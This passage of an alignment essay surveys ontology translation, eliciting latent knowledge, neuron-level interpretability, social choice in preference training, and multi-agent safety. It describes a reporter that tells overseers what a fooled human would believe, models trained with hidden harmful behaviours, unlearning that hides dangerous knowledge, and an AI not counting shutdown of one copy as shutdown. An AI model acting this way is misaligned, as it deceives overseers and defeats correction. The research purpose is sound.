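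Other goals have no good translation. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of their goals no longer make sense. In a simple version, an agent thinks a god is pleased whenever the agent prays and displeased whenever it doesn't, and that a bell rings only when the god is pleased. The agent's utility is 1 if the god is pleased and 0 otherwise. It then learns that the bell rings at random half the time, whatever it does, so its new model has only one state. The best map under de Blanc's method matches that state with "pleased" and "displeased" at 50% each. Every action now has a utility of one half, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

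The method returned a map anyway. The leftover mismatch of 6 bits is a warning sign, since a perfect translation would leave zero. A cautious designer would want the agent to stop and consult someone when the mismatch is large.

Most changes in physics have been more like the corridor than the bell. Special relativity gives nearly the same predictions as Newton's theory at low speeds, so the evidence for the new theory also showed how to translate the old one. But de Blanc's method needs both models written out in full, and nobody has done that for a large neural network's ontology. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

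### A reporter that translates and one that imitates

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, discuss this problem for models that learn their own ontology. In their example, developers train a predictor to forecast what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions whose predicted results look good. If the AI is guarding a diamond, some plans would let a thief take it while the camera still shows it in place. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but the predicted video looks fine.

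The developers therefore train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations that people can judge correctly. At least two kinds of reporter would get every training question right:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
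- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developers most need the reporter.

A direct translator is a map between ontologies, like φ. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center calls learning this map the core difficulty and says it is closely related to *ontology identification*, the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a learned model. De Blanc could compare two known models state by state, but here one model is in a network's weights and the other is in people's heads. The training answers constrain the map only where people can check it.

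The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample to a whole group of remedies that reward something a translator does and a simulator doesn't. For example, a translator's answers should respond to changes in the predictor's internal state, so developers might reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to that state or hard to predict. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would think consistent with the video. Its answers would vary as required, but they would still reflect only what a person could believe. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, this strategy does too, so training that favours simple, fast reporters would also favour it.

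Counting each of these proposals as a separate failure would overstate the evidence, because the same flaw defeats them all. The counterexample is also weaker evidence than an observed failure. The Alignment Research Center wants methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if training could plausibly produce a bad reporter, without establishing how often real training would do so.

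### Proposals that need shared or stable concepts

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. A young child who thinks a tall glass holds more than a wide one will have trouble agreeing with an adult on a fair division of juice, even if both want to be fair. Rane and colleagues also compare an Aristotelian physicist with a Newtonian one. Both talk about "motion", but the Aristotelian means changes of quality and the Newtonian means the mechanics of moving bodies. Rane and colleagues think neither can assess the other's claims in their own terms.

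One of their examples from machine learning is an image classifier that learned to label pictures "wolf" when there was snow in the background. The classifier never had the right concept, whereas the diamond-making AI had the right one and then stopped using it. Testing today's model on varied pictures could expose the classifier's mistake, but it would reveal little about what a more capable successor will do with the concept.

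Several proposals described earlier need people and the AI to share concepts at the start and to go on sharing them:

- Human feedback works as intended only if the system generalizes from the ratings using roughly the concepts the raters had in mind.
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can work only if the AI's description of the world includes whatever the user cares about.
- Impact regularization requires someone to choose the terms in which to measure a change to the environment.
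- Utility indifference and POST both depend on what counts as a shutdown. An AI that came to think of itself as a program with many copies might not regard turning off one computer as a shutdown at all.

MIRI's technical research agenda called value learning a vital problem because "beneficial behavior" is so hard to specify concretely. Learning values from people avoids writing the definition by hand, but the learned values still have to refer to something in the AI's model.

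Boxing is an exception, because restricting an AI's physical outputs doesn't require the AI to share any concept with the people who built the box. If concepts turned out to be unstable, the five proposals above could fail together while boxing was unaffected. Boxing could still fail for unrelated reasons.

### When a translation is guaranteed

Some researchers think the world itself limits how different two ontologies can be. On the *natural abstraction* view, many kinds of mind would settle on roughly the same concepts, because some ways of summarizing the world are useful to almost anything that has to predict it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. A *latent* is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but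 may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means Λ explains everything the two observations have in common. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time, and let Λ be which kind it is. If X₁ and X₂ are single tosses, mediation holds, but redundancy fails because one toss reduces the uncertainty about Λ only from 1 bit to about 0.47. If each observation is instead a batch of 1,000 tosses, either batch alone determines Λ almost perfectly, so Λ is very nearly natural.

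Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can recover her latent from every latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent has to carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a natural latent is part of that information. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's has to be recoverable from each of them alone. The theorem also holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately.

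This partly answers de Blanc's temperature example. Wentworth and Lorell's standard case of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Widely separated parts of the gas have the same temperature, and their details are otherwise independent. An AI could replace atoms in its model with something stranger, but if it still made the same predictions about those parts of the gas, its new latents would still determine the temperature.

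The guarantee covers only observations on which the two models agree, and an agent usually adopts a new theory because the old one made a wrong prediction. Natural latents also don't always exist. Temperature is one, but it is much less clear that "harm" or "consent" is. The theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it, so a developer could still end up with a human simulator.

### Do different models learn the same concepts?

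Wentworth and Lorell think concepts converge in practice more than anyone can yet guarantee. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning. Engineers can merge separately trained networks, or graft parts of one onto another, and get a working network. Wentworth and Lorell also cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

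Researchers have also found familiar structures inside individual models. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *the world inside neural networks* that models represent the days of the week and the months as loops. Image models arrange colours by hue, saturation and lightness, and a genomic model lays out the tree of life on a curved surface.

This is good evidence that current systems share many concepts with people and with one another. But language models learn largely from human writing, which already divides the world into human concepts, so some of the agreement comes from the data. An AI that went far beyond human science would have less of this guidance. Goodfire's researchers also found a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers in a model of gene regulation, where it appeared as a clean curve. So a model can have a useful concept that people lack, and people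 can sometimes learn it by looking inside the model, but we can't infer from one success how many such concepts they have missed.

### Sparse autoencoders and the search for one set of concepts

To check whether a concept survives further training, researchers need a way to find it in the network. Until recently the leading tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. Researchers turned to it because single neurons seemed to be *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to unrelated things.

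If a network had one definite set of concepts and the tool for finding them worked, independent attempts to map the network should find the same set. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the same AI got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* reports that sparse autoencoders consistently fail to remove polysemanticity.

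These problems may come from the tool, so they are weak evidence that a network's concepts are unstable. But they make stability hard to measure. If two maps of the same model differ, a difference between maps of an old model and a new one can't show that a concept has changed.

### The return to single neurons

Neurons avoid part of this problem because they are already in the network, so every team that examines it starts with the same ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

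In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped popularize the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but now thinks researchers misread the evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of them have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

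Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. GPT-2 XL allows a fairer comparison with the past. Cammarata's earlier project could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons, and the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports an objection from Neel Nanda, whose own team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Nanda also worries that neurons with innocent meanings could be part of a dangerous plan when they fire together.

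In the follow-up paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more careful about definitions. They tested whether a short description of a neuron lets another model predict its behaviour. That model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the studied model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

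In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is consistent, but a name shared by two unrelated things is not much of a concept in the ordinary sense. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of a model's layers, but this finding is about one finished model and doesn't show what will happen when developers train a new one.

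Even a neuron that tracks only one thing may track something people have no word for. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics looking at the part of a model that tracks entropy. The concept is clean, but the researcher would struggle to recognize it. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues more generally that a network could consist of basic features that aren't all interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi highlights one of Cammarata's neurons, which tracks the righteousness people feel when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative. People can understand that concept once someone describes it, but few would have thought to look for it.

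### What happens to concepts as models change

Cammarata found some evidence of how concepts change as models grow by training improved versions of the same image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A goal about cars would be easy to translate between them, because each new concept falls under an old one. But all these models were learning to recognize ordinary objects in the same training data, so there was no reason to abandon the concept of a car, as there was to abandon the diamond-making AI's concept of atoms.

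Further training is a more direct test, because developers can compare the same neurons before and after. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that researchers had deliberately given hidden or harmful behaviours, and found that the additional training reused functions that neurons already had. It also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of them appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. This suggests that concepts can survive a developer's attempt to remove them. Both results concern modest changes to a finished model, and a system that rebuilt its picture of the world over years of research could change far more.

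## The assumption that an AI serves one principal

Even if an AI had a stable and accurate concept of what people want, its developers would still have to decide which people it serves and what it should do when those people disagree. Many alignment proposals avoid this problem by giving the AI a single principal.

### How one principal enters the design

The assumption is explicit in an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and an AI receive the same reward and the AI has to learn from the human what that reward depends on. If a robot is making one pot for two people, and one wants tea while the other wants coffee, it can learn both preferences perfectly and still not know what to make, because there is no single reward that everyone shares.

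Paul Christiano's definition of *intent alignment* also concerns one person. An AI is aligned in this sense if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if the operator wants something that harms others.

The assumption is harder to see in training on human feedback, where developers fit one reward model to the comparisons of many raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the result a "mythical" user, whose utility function best explains everyone's answers. Such a user may not exist, because, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out, a type of model that explains each person's choices may be unable to explain the choices of the whole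 population.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Of these, 91% named no specific group of people whose values the AI should follow, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Ouyang and colleagues were an exception, explaining that they had aligned GPT-3 with a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers. The sample leans towards human feedback, because Smart and colleagues chose papers that cite four well-known works on feedback and AI assistants. Some researchers also leave the group unnamed deliberately because they want a method that would work for any group, so an unnamed group doesn't necessarily mean that a paper assumes everyone agrees.

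### When a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A, which they value at 1, and give B a value of 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which they value at 10, and give A a value of 0. Then:

average value of A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

average value of B = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.0

If all raters pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. Further training then pushes the AI towards A, although B is worth more than six times as much on average.

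The votes don't contain the information needed to avoid this. If the 60% valued A at 10 and the 40% valued B at 1, the votes would be the same, but A would be the better answer, by 6.0 to 0.4 on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover the order of the average values, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind.

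Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

Inconsistent raters make the problem less severe. If they choose according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, those who mildly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost always pick B. A's share of the votes falls to about 44%, so B wins. If β rises above about 1.6, A wins again. Raters who follow their preferences more reliably therefore reveal less about how strong those preferences are.

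All these averages make sense only if we can compare one person's values with another's. We can't work out how to do that from people's choices alone, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. If the second group just tends to use bigger numbers, there is no longer a case for B.

### Preference training as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another possible answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

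With two answers, this is a majority vote. With three or more, an answer can win without being the majority's favourite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 of its pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore wins overall, although three of the five people prefer blue.

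Red may well be the better choice, although *Jackpot!* presents this result as counterintuitive. Suppose the three people who prefer blue value it at 1 and red at 0.9, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0. The average value is then 0.94 for red and 0.6 for blue. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which can make the winners bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason some models feel like "the safe average".

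Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda and average value give the same ranking if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The rankings can differ when people disagree much more about some answers than others, as they do about the Pell Grant.

Hidden context can also arise when raters apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on ratings of helpfulness, ratings of harmlessness, or both, and tested them with prompts designed to get harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, which preserved the disagreement that a single score had hidden. Judging answers by the bottom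 of the range cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### How much value can training lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the trained system's average utility. In the example with consistent raters, always giving answer A has a distortion of 4.0 / 0.6, or about 6.7.

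They then ask how large the distortion can get if everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people choose according to the Boltzmann model. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. At β = 5, where users are fairly consistent, even the best method can guarantee only about 39% of the achievable average.

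*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in pairwise comparisons, instead of giving each answer a score. It would still choose A in the example with consistent raters, because A wins the only comparison.

Standard human feedback has a worse guarantee. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the limit. Developers also usually keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β if raters compare answers very different from those the model normally gives. *Direct preference optimization*, a popular method that needs no separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis. If both methods serve a divided population badly for this reason, their failures should count as little more than one failure.

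These are worst cases, in populations constructed to make the votes misleading, so typical losses may be much smaller. Developers can also collect more information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions.

Developers could also give different users different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) imagine two responses and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mix of responses has an average value of one half, but giving each type its favourite raises the average to 1. The same approach would raise the average in the 60/40 example to 4.6. Their algorithm learns a single model that adapts to the groups each user belongs to, and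 with enough data it achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for every group at once. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

Giving each person their own answer works well for coffee, because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's, but it doesn't settle what an AI should do when one user asks for help with something that would harm another.

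### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved the most famous result about combining preferences in 1951. Suppose a rule takes everyone's ranking of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and produces one ranking for the group. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
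- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always determine the group's.

Borda violates the second condition. If we remove green from the colour example, blue beats red by three votes to two, so red won only because green was an option, even though nobody ranked green first. Halpern and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem. AI-generated answers often include several wordings of the same idea, and adding another wording can change the rewards of the other answers.

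Mishra, in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule would let developers train AI on human feedback while treating every rater equally. This claim is too strong, since the Borda count treats all raters equally and fails a different one of Arrow's conditions. Mishra also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen to argue that a democratic process can't let more than one rater build private ethical preferences into an AI regardless of what the others think. Sen showed that giving two people the final say over their own private matters can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences, but only for some combinations of preferences.

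Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, so it can't explain the failure in the 60/40 example. It also doesn't rule out averaging people's values if we know how strong their preferences are on a common scale. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) describes a large literature on relaxing Arrow's conditions and on combining other kinds of information, such as grades and approvals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls such impossibility results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for preference training, which seems right.

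Real reward models can fail in ways that ordinary voting rules don't. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if a reward model scores answers by adding up weighted features, it can rank Y above X even when every rater prefers X. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the one between X and Y may have little effect on the overall fit.

Raters may also have a reason to lie. If the three people who prefer blue claim to like red least, blue wins with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but only because the AI is again serving one principal.

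### Adding preferences up or negotiating standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise preference aggregation, also set out the main theoretical argument for it. It comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, that they all hold the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers X to Y whenever everyone else does. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

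U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem combines many principals' utility functions into one, but it doesn't specify the weights. In the 60/40 example, equal weights favour B. A wins only if each member of the majority counts more than about 6.7 times as much as each member of the minority. Harsanyi argued for equal weights because he thought a fair judge should imagine having the same chance of being anyone, but people can reject that argument without violating any of the theorem's axioms.

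Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that aggregation often starts from the wrong data. Raters who call an answer harmless are judging it by a standard, and may not benefit from the answer. Even an accurate record of what people would enjoy can be a poor guide to what an AI should do. Most users might say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders may still deserve a veto.

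Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each kind of AI with standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. People would have to agree on these rules but not on a ranking of every possible outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think the approach is more realistic politically, because companies and governments have little incentive to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially. Self-interested developers could still accept rules that benefit everyone.

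The obvious objection is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI could follow rules that people would hypothetically accept, and that each party can run its own AI when it barely affects outsiders. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when an AI seriously harms others, and hope that people would at least negotiate minimal safety standards. The proposal is least convincing for these cases, because a party that expects to gain a decisive advantage from its AI has the least reason to negotiate. Relying on hypothetical agreement also gives much power to whoever works out what people would have agreed to.

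### One or many humans, one or many AIs

Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), classify situations by how many human stakeholders hand a task to how many AI systems:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One human stakeholder | single/single | single/multi |
| Several human stakeholders | multi/single | multi/multi |

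An institution can count as one stakeholder if its members are united enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when members are united enough.

They report that most technical research on catastrophic risk has been about the single/single case, and they don't expect that case to last. Once one person can control a powerful AI, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have a commercial incentive to sell copies, and other groups will try to build their own.

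The columns of the table also assume that an AI is one unified agent. Goals, knowledge, plans and the means to act can be separated, though it is natural to imagine them together in an AI because a person has them all in one body. A company's board, for instance, makes plans that other people carry out. Developers could likewise have one AI make plans for a goal that the user has written down, and another carry them out. A planner with no goals of its own might be easier to make safe, but checking each part separately could miss what the whole system does.

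*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this criticism to safety research. It argues that most current methods, including human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning, were developed with a single powerful AI in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might instead first appear as a "patchwork" of more limited agents. In the paper's example, one agent coordinates a financial report, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. None of them could produce the report alone. If a patchwork became generally capable, people might not notice at first, because there might be no clear moment when it happened.

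Their case is partly economic, since a cheap specialized model is often good enough for a task. They also argued that individual models were limited, as most could not complete three-hour software tasks. That evidence is out of date, because leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single general system therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2025, although companies still have reasons to combine many cheaper ones.

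Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market rules for transactions between agents, safety measures for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The agents would work in a controlled environment, and people would check their outputs before those outputs affected the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. They also note that many agents may be copies of one model, which could reduce conflicts within the group. But shared blind spots would weaken any layer that relied on copies to check one another.

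### The case for starting with one principal

An AI that can't reliably do what one person wants won't reliably carry out a parliament's decision either. Critch and Krueger accept that doing what one person wants is still hard in many areas, and studying a hard problem in its simplest form is sensible.

Some researchers also think the worst outcomes don't depend on whose values the AI serves. People who disagree about politics or copyright can still agree that they don't want an AI to kill them. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that there was "No need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid egregious catastrophes.

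On this view, existing institutions can deal with the remaining disagreements. Courts, companies and legislatures already turn conflicting wishes into decisions, and an AI that follows instructions could carry out those decisions. In support, Critch and Krueger give two examples of successful coordination. In 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. Engineers with no formal hierarchy have also long governed the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus".

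This defence means we can't discount MIRI's failed attempts to design a corrigible agent on the ground that MIRI assumed only one principal. An AI that can serve many people also has to work when they all want the same thing, which is much like having one principal, so adding more principals would not have made those attempts succeed. Proposals that try to satisfy all of someone's preferences may be exceptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that following a limited set of norms would take much less information, so the usual framing may have made the task harder than necessary.

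The defence is weaker when it leaves many-party questions for later. Developers who train on pooled ratings have already answered one of those questions with something close to the Borda count, usually without any institution having chosen that rule. Institutions may also be too slow. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms interacted to cause a sudden stock market collapse. And a principal who already controls a powerful AI may see no reason to let an institution decide how to use it.

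Critch and Krueger recommend working out the technical problems that arise with many people and many AIs before the world has to face them, though they don't predict whether institutions will cope. Some of that work can start before the one-person problem is solved. For example, developers can already test whether a reward model ranks an answer below one that every rater liked less, and whether adding a reworded answer changes the winner.

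## How shared assumptions are found

Somebody has already noticed each of the four assumptions described so far. Smart and colleagues found evidence of one by reading many papers, and Thornley examined another with proofs. Researchers can also use such methods to look for assumptions that nobody has named yet. Researchers in other fields have more experience with these methods than alignment researchers do.

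### Comparing the premises of models that agree

Evolutionary biology provides a well-documented case. Natural selection favours individuals that leave more offspring than their neighbours, but biologists have long argued about whether it also acts on groups, so that a trait can spread because groups with it do better, even if it harms the individuals that have it. *Meta-heuristic Strategies in Scientific Judgment* (Hey, 2011) describes the mathematical models of this *group selection* that biologists built from the 1940s to the 1970s. In these models, group selection could happen, but most biologists took them to show that it needed conditions too extreme to be common in nature. By 1976 John Maynard Smith, who had built one of the best-known models, was calling this the "orthodox view".

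Michael Wade then tried group selection on flour beetles. He started with 192 groups of 16 adults and divided them into four sets of 48. After 37 days, long enough for an egg to become an adult, he counted the beetles in each group and used some of them to found the next 48 groups in each set:

- In one set, he split the largest group into as many new groups of 16 as he could, then did the same with the next largest until he had 48.
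- In another, he started with the smallest group and worked upwards.
- In the control set, every group supplied 16 beetles for one new group, so selection could act only on individuals.
- In the last set, he chose the parent groups at random.

By the third generation, groups in the first set averaged over 40 more adults than those in the control set, and by the fifth they averaged over 100 more. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, groups bred to be large averaged 178 beetles and groups bred to be small averaged 20.

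This was hard to square with the orthodox view, so in 1978 Wade went back to twelve of the models and compared their premises. He found five recurring assumptions:

- The frequency of a single gene variant affects a group's survival or its contribution to the next generation.
- Migrants from every group mix in one pool, and new groups form by drawing from it at random.
- A group sends the same number of migrants to the pool whatever its size.
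- Groups differ genetically mainly by chance.
- Selection between groups works against selection between individuals.

Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions make group selection look weaker. One of them is that new groups form from a common pool of migrants. Suppose half the groups consist entirely of cooperators and the other half have none. If new groups of 16 form from a common pool, most will have between six and ten cooperators, and the differences between groups that group selection needs largely disappear. If each new group comes from a single old one, it will have either 16 cooperators or none.

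Four of the five assumptions were simplifications that modellers knew to be false, and some made the mathematics much easier. Hey thinks none of them is a particular problem in a single model. But because the models all simplified in much the same way, their agreement added far less support than twelve separate results would have.

The philosopher William Wimsatt used this case to illustrate *pseudo-robustness*. A result is robust if several at least partly independent ways of deriving it all give the same result, but these models only seemed independent. Odenbaugh (2013) argues in *Robustness Redux* that a pseudo-robust result can be as important as a robust one. According to Houkes and Vaesen in *Robust!*, the philosopher Jim Woodward goes further and thinks that checking whether different models agree has little scientific use except to reveal hidden assumptions they share.

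Wade kept his groups of beetles completely isolated, which the models also predicted would help group selection, and he chose which groups would reproduce. So his experiment did not show that group selection is common in nature, but it did give him a reason to look for a mistake the models shared.

A comparison like Wade's produces a list of the assumptions that models share, provided their premises are clear enough to compare. It doesn't show which assumptions are false or which ones matter. For example, all twelve models also assumed that offspring inherit their parents' genes, which is not a concern. Wade could pick out the suspicious assumptions because he knew something about how real animals migrate. Alignment proposals rarely state their premises as exactly as mathematical models do, so most of the work would be writing them out.

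### Changing one assumption

Someone who doubts a premise can replace it and check whether the result still holds. In *Group selection on a quantitative character*, Slatkin and Wade (1978) did this with the assumption of a migrant pool by comparing two ways animals might colonize empty habitats.

Maynard Smith's own model shows how the method works. Mice live in haystacks, and one pair founds each colony. Selfish mice take over any haystack that contains both kinds, but a haystack of altruists produces 1 + b times as many mice as a selfish one. If P is the proportion of haystacks that are altruistic, the proportion of altruists among the mice that scatter at harvest is

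A = P(1 + b) / (1 + bP)

If the mice then pair up at random, the proportion of altruistic haystacks next year is A². With b = 1 and P = 0.5, A is 2/3 and next year's proportion is 0.44, so altruism declines. Now suppose that a fraction r of the altruists mate only with each other. Next year's proportion becomes

rA + (1 − r)A²

With r = 0.8 the proportion is 0.62 and altruism spreads, so the failure depended on random mating. But with r = 0.2 the proportion is 0.49 and altruism still declines. Someone who tried only r = 0.2 might have wrongly concluded that the mating assumption made no difference.

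The method can also mislead if several assumptions would each cause the failure on their own. Removing one then doesn't prevent the failure, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that it isn't a cause. Removing five assumptions one at a time takes only five tests, but testing every combination of keeping and dropping them takes 32.

Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, distinguish between changing a model's numbers, changing its structural assumptions, and rebuilding it in a different framework. They suggest that rebuilding may be most useful when the result disappears. One of their examples is models of how communication between scientists affects what a community learns. Several models reproduced an early set of results. Borg and colleagues then built one in which scientists exchange arguments, and it gave different results. They traced the difference to assumptions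 that the earlier models lacked, which helped show where the earlier results apply.

Odenbaugh raises a difficulty with replacing a doubtful assumption. If the replacement is true, we can use it and don't need to compare the new model with the old one. If it is another simplification, it is also open to doubt. Odenbaugh thinks this is manageable as long as the worry is about particular simplifications and not about simplification in general.

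Alignment researchers can easily change one assumption in a small model. Everitt and colleagues put the reward function inside the environment, where the agent could reach it, and then varied how the agent used that function. Changing only one assumption in a full proposal is much harder. Thornley's plan to drop Completeness, for instance, also needed a new reward function and a new measure of usefulness. If such a proposal succeeds where others failed, researchers may not be able to tell which change was responsible.

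### Reading the premises of an impossibility proof

A proof can sometimes explain why a whole family of attempts failed. In complexity theory, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied programs that can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of one fixed kind. They found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different.

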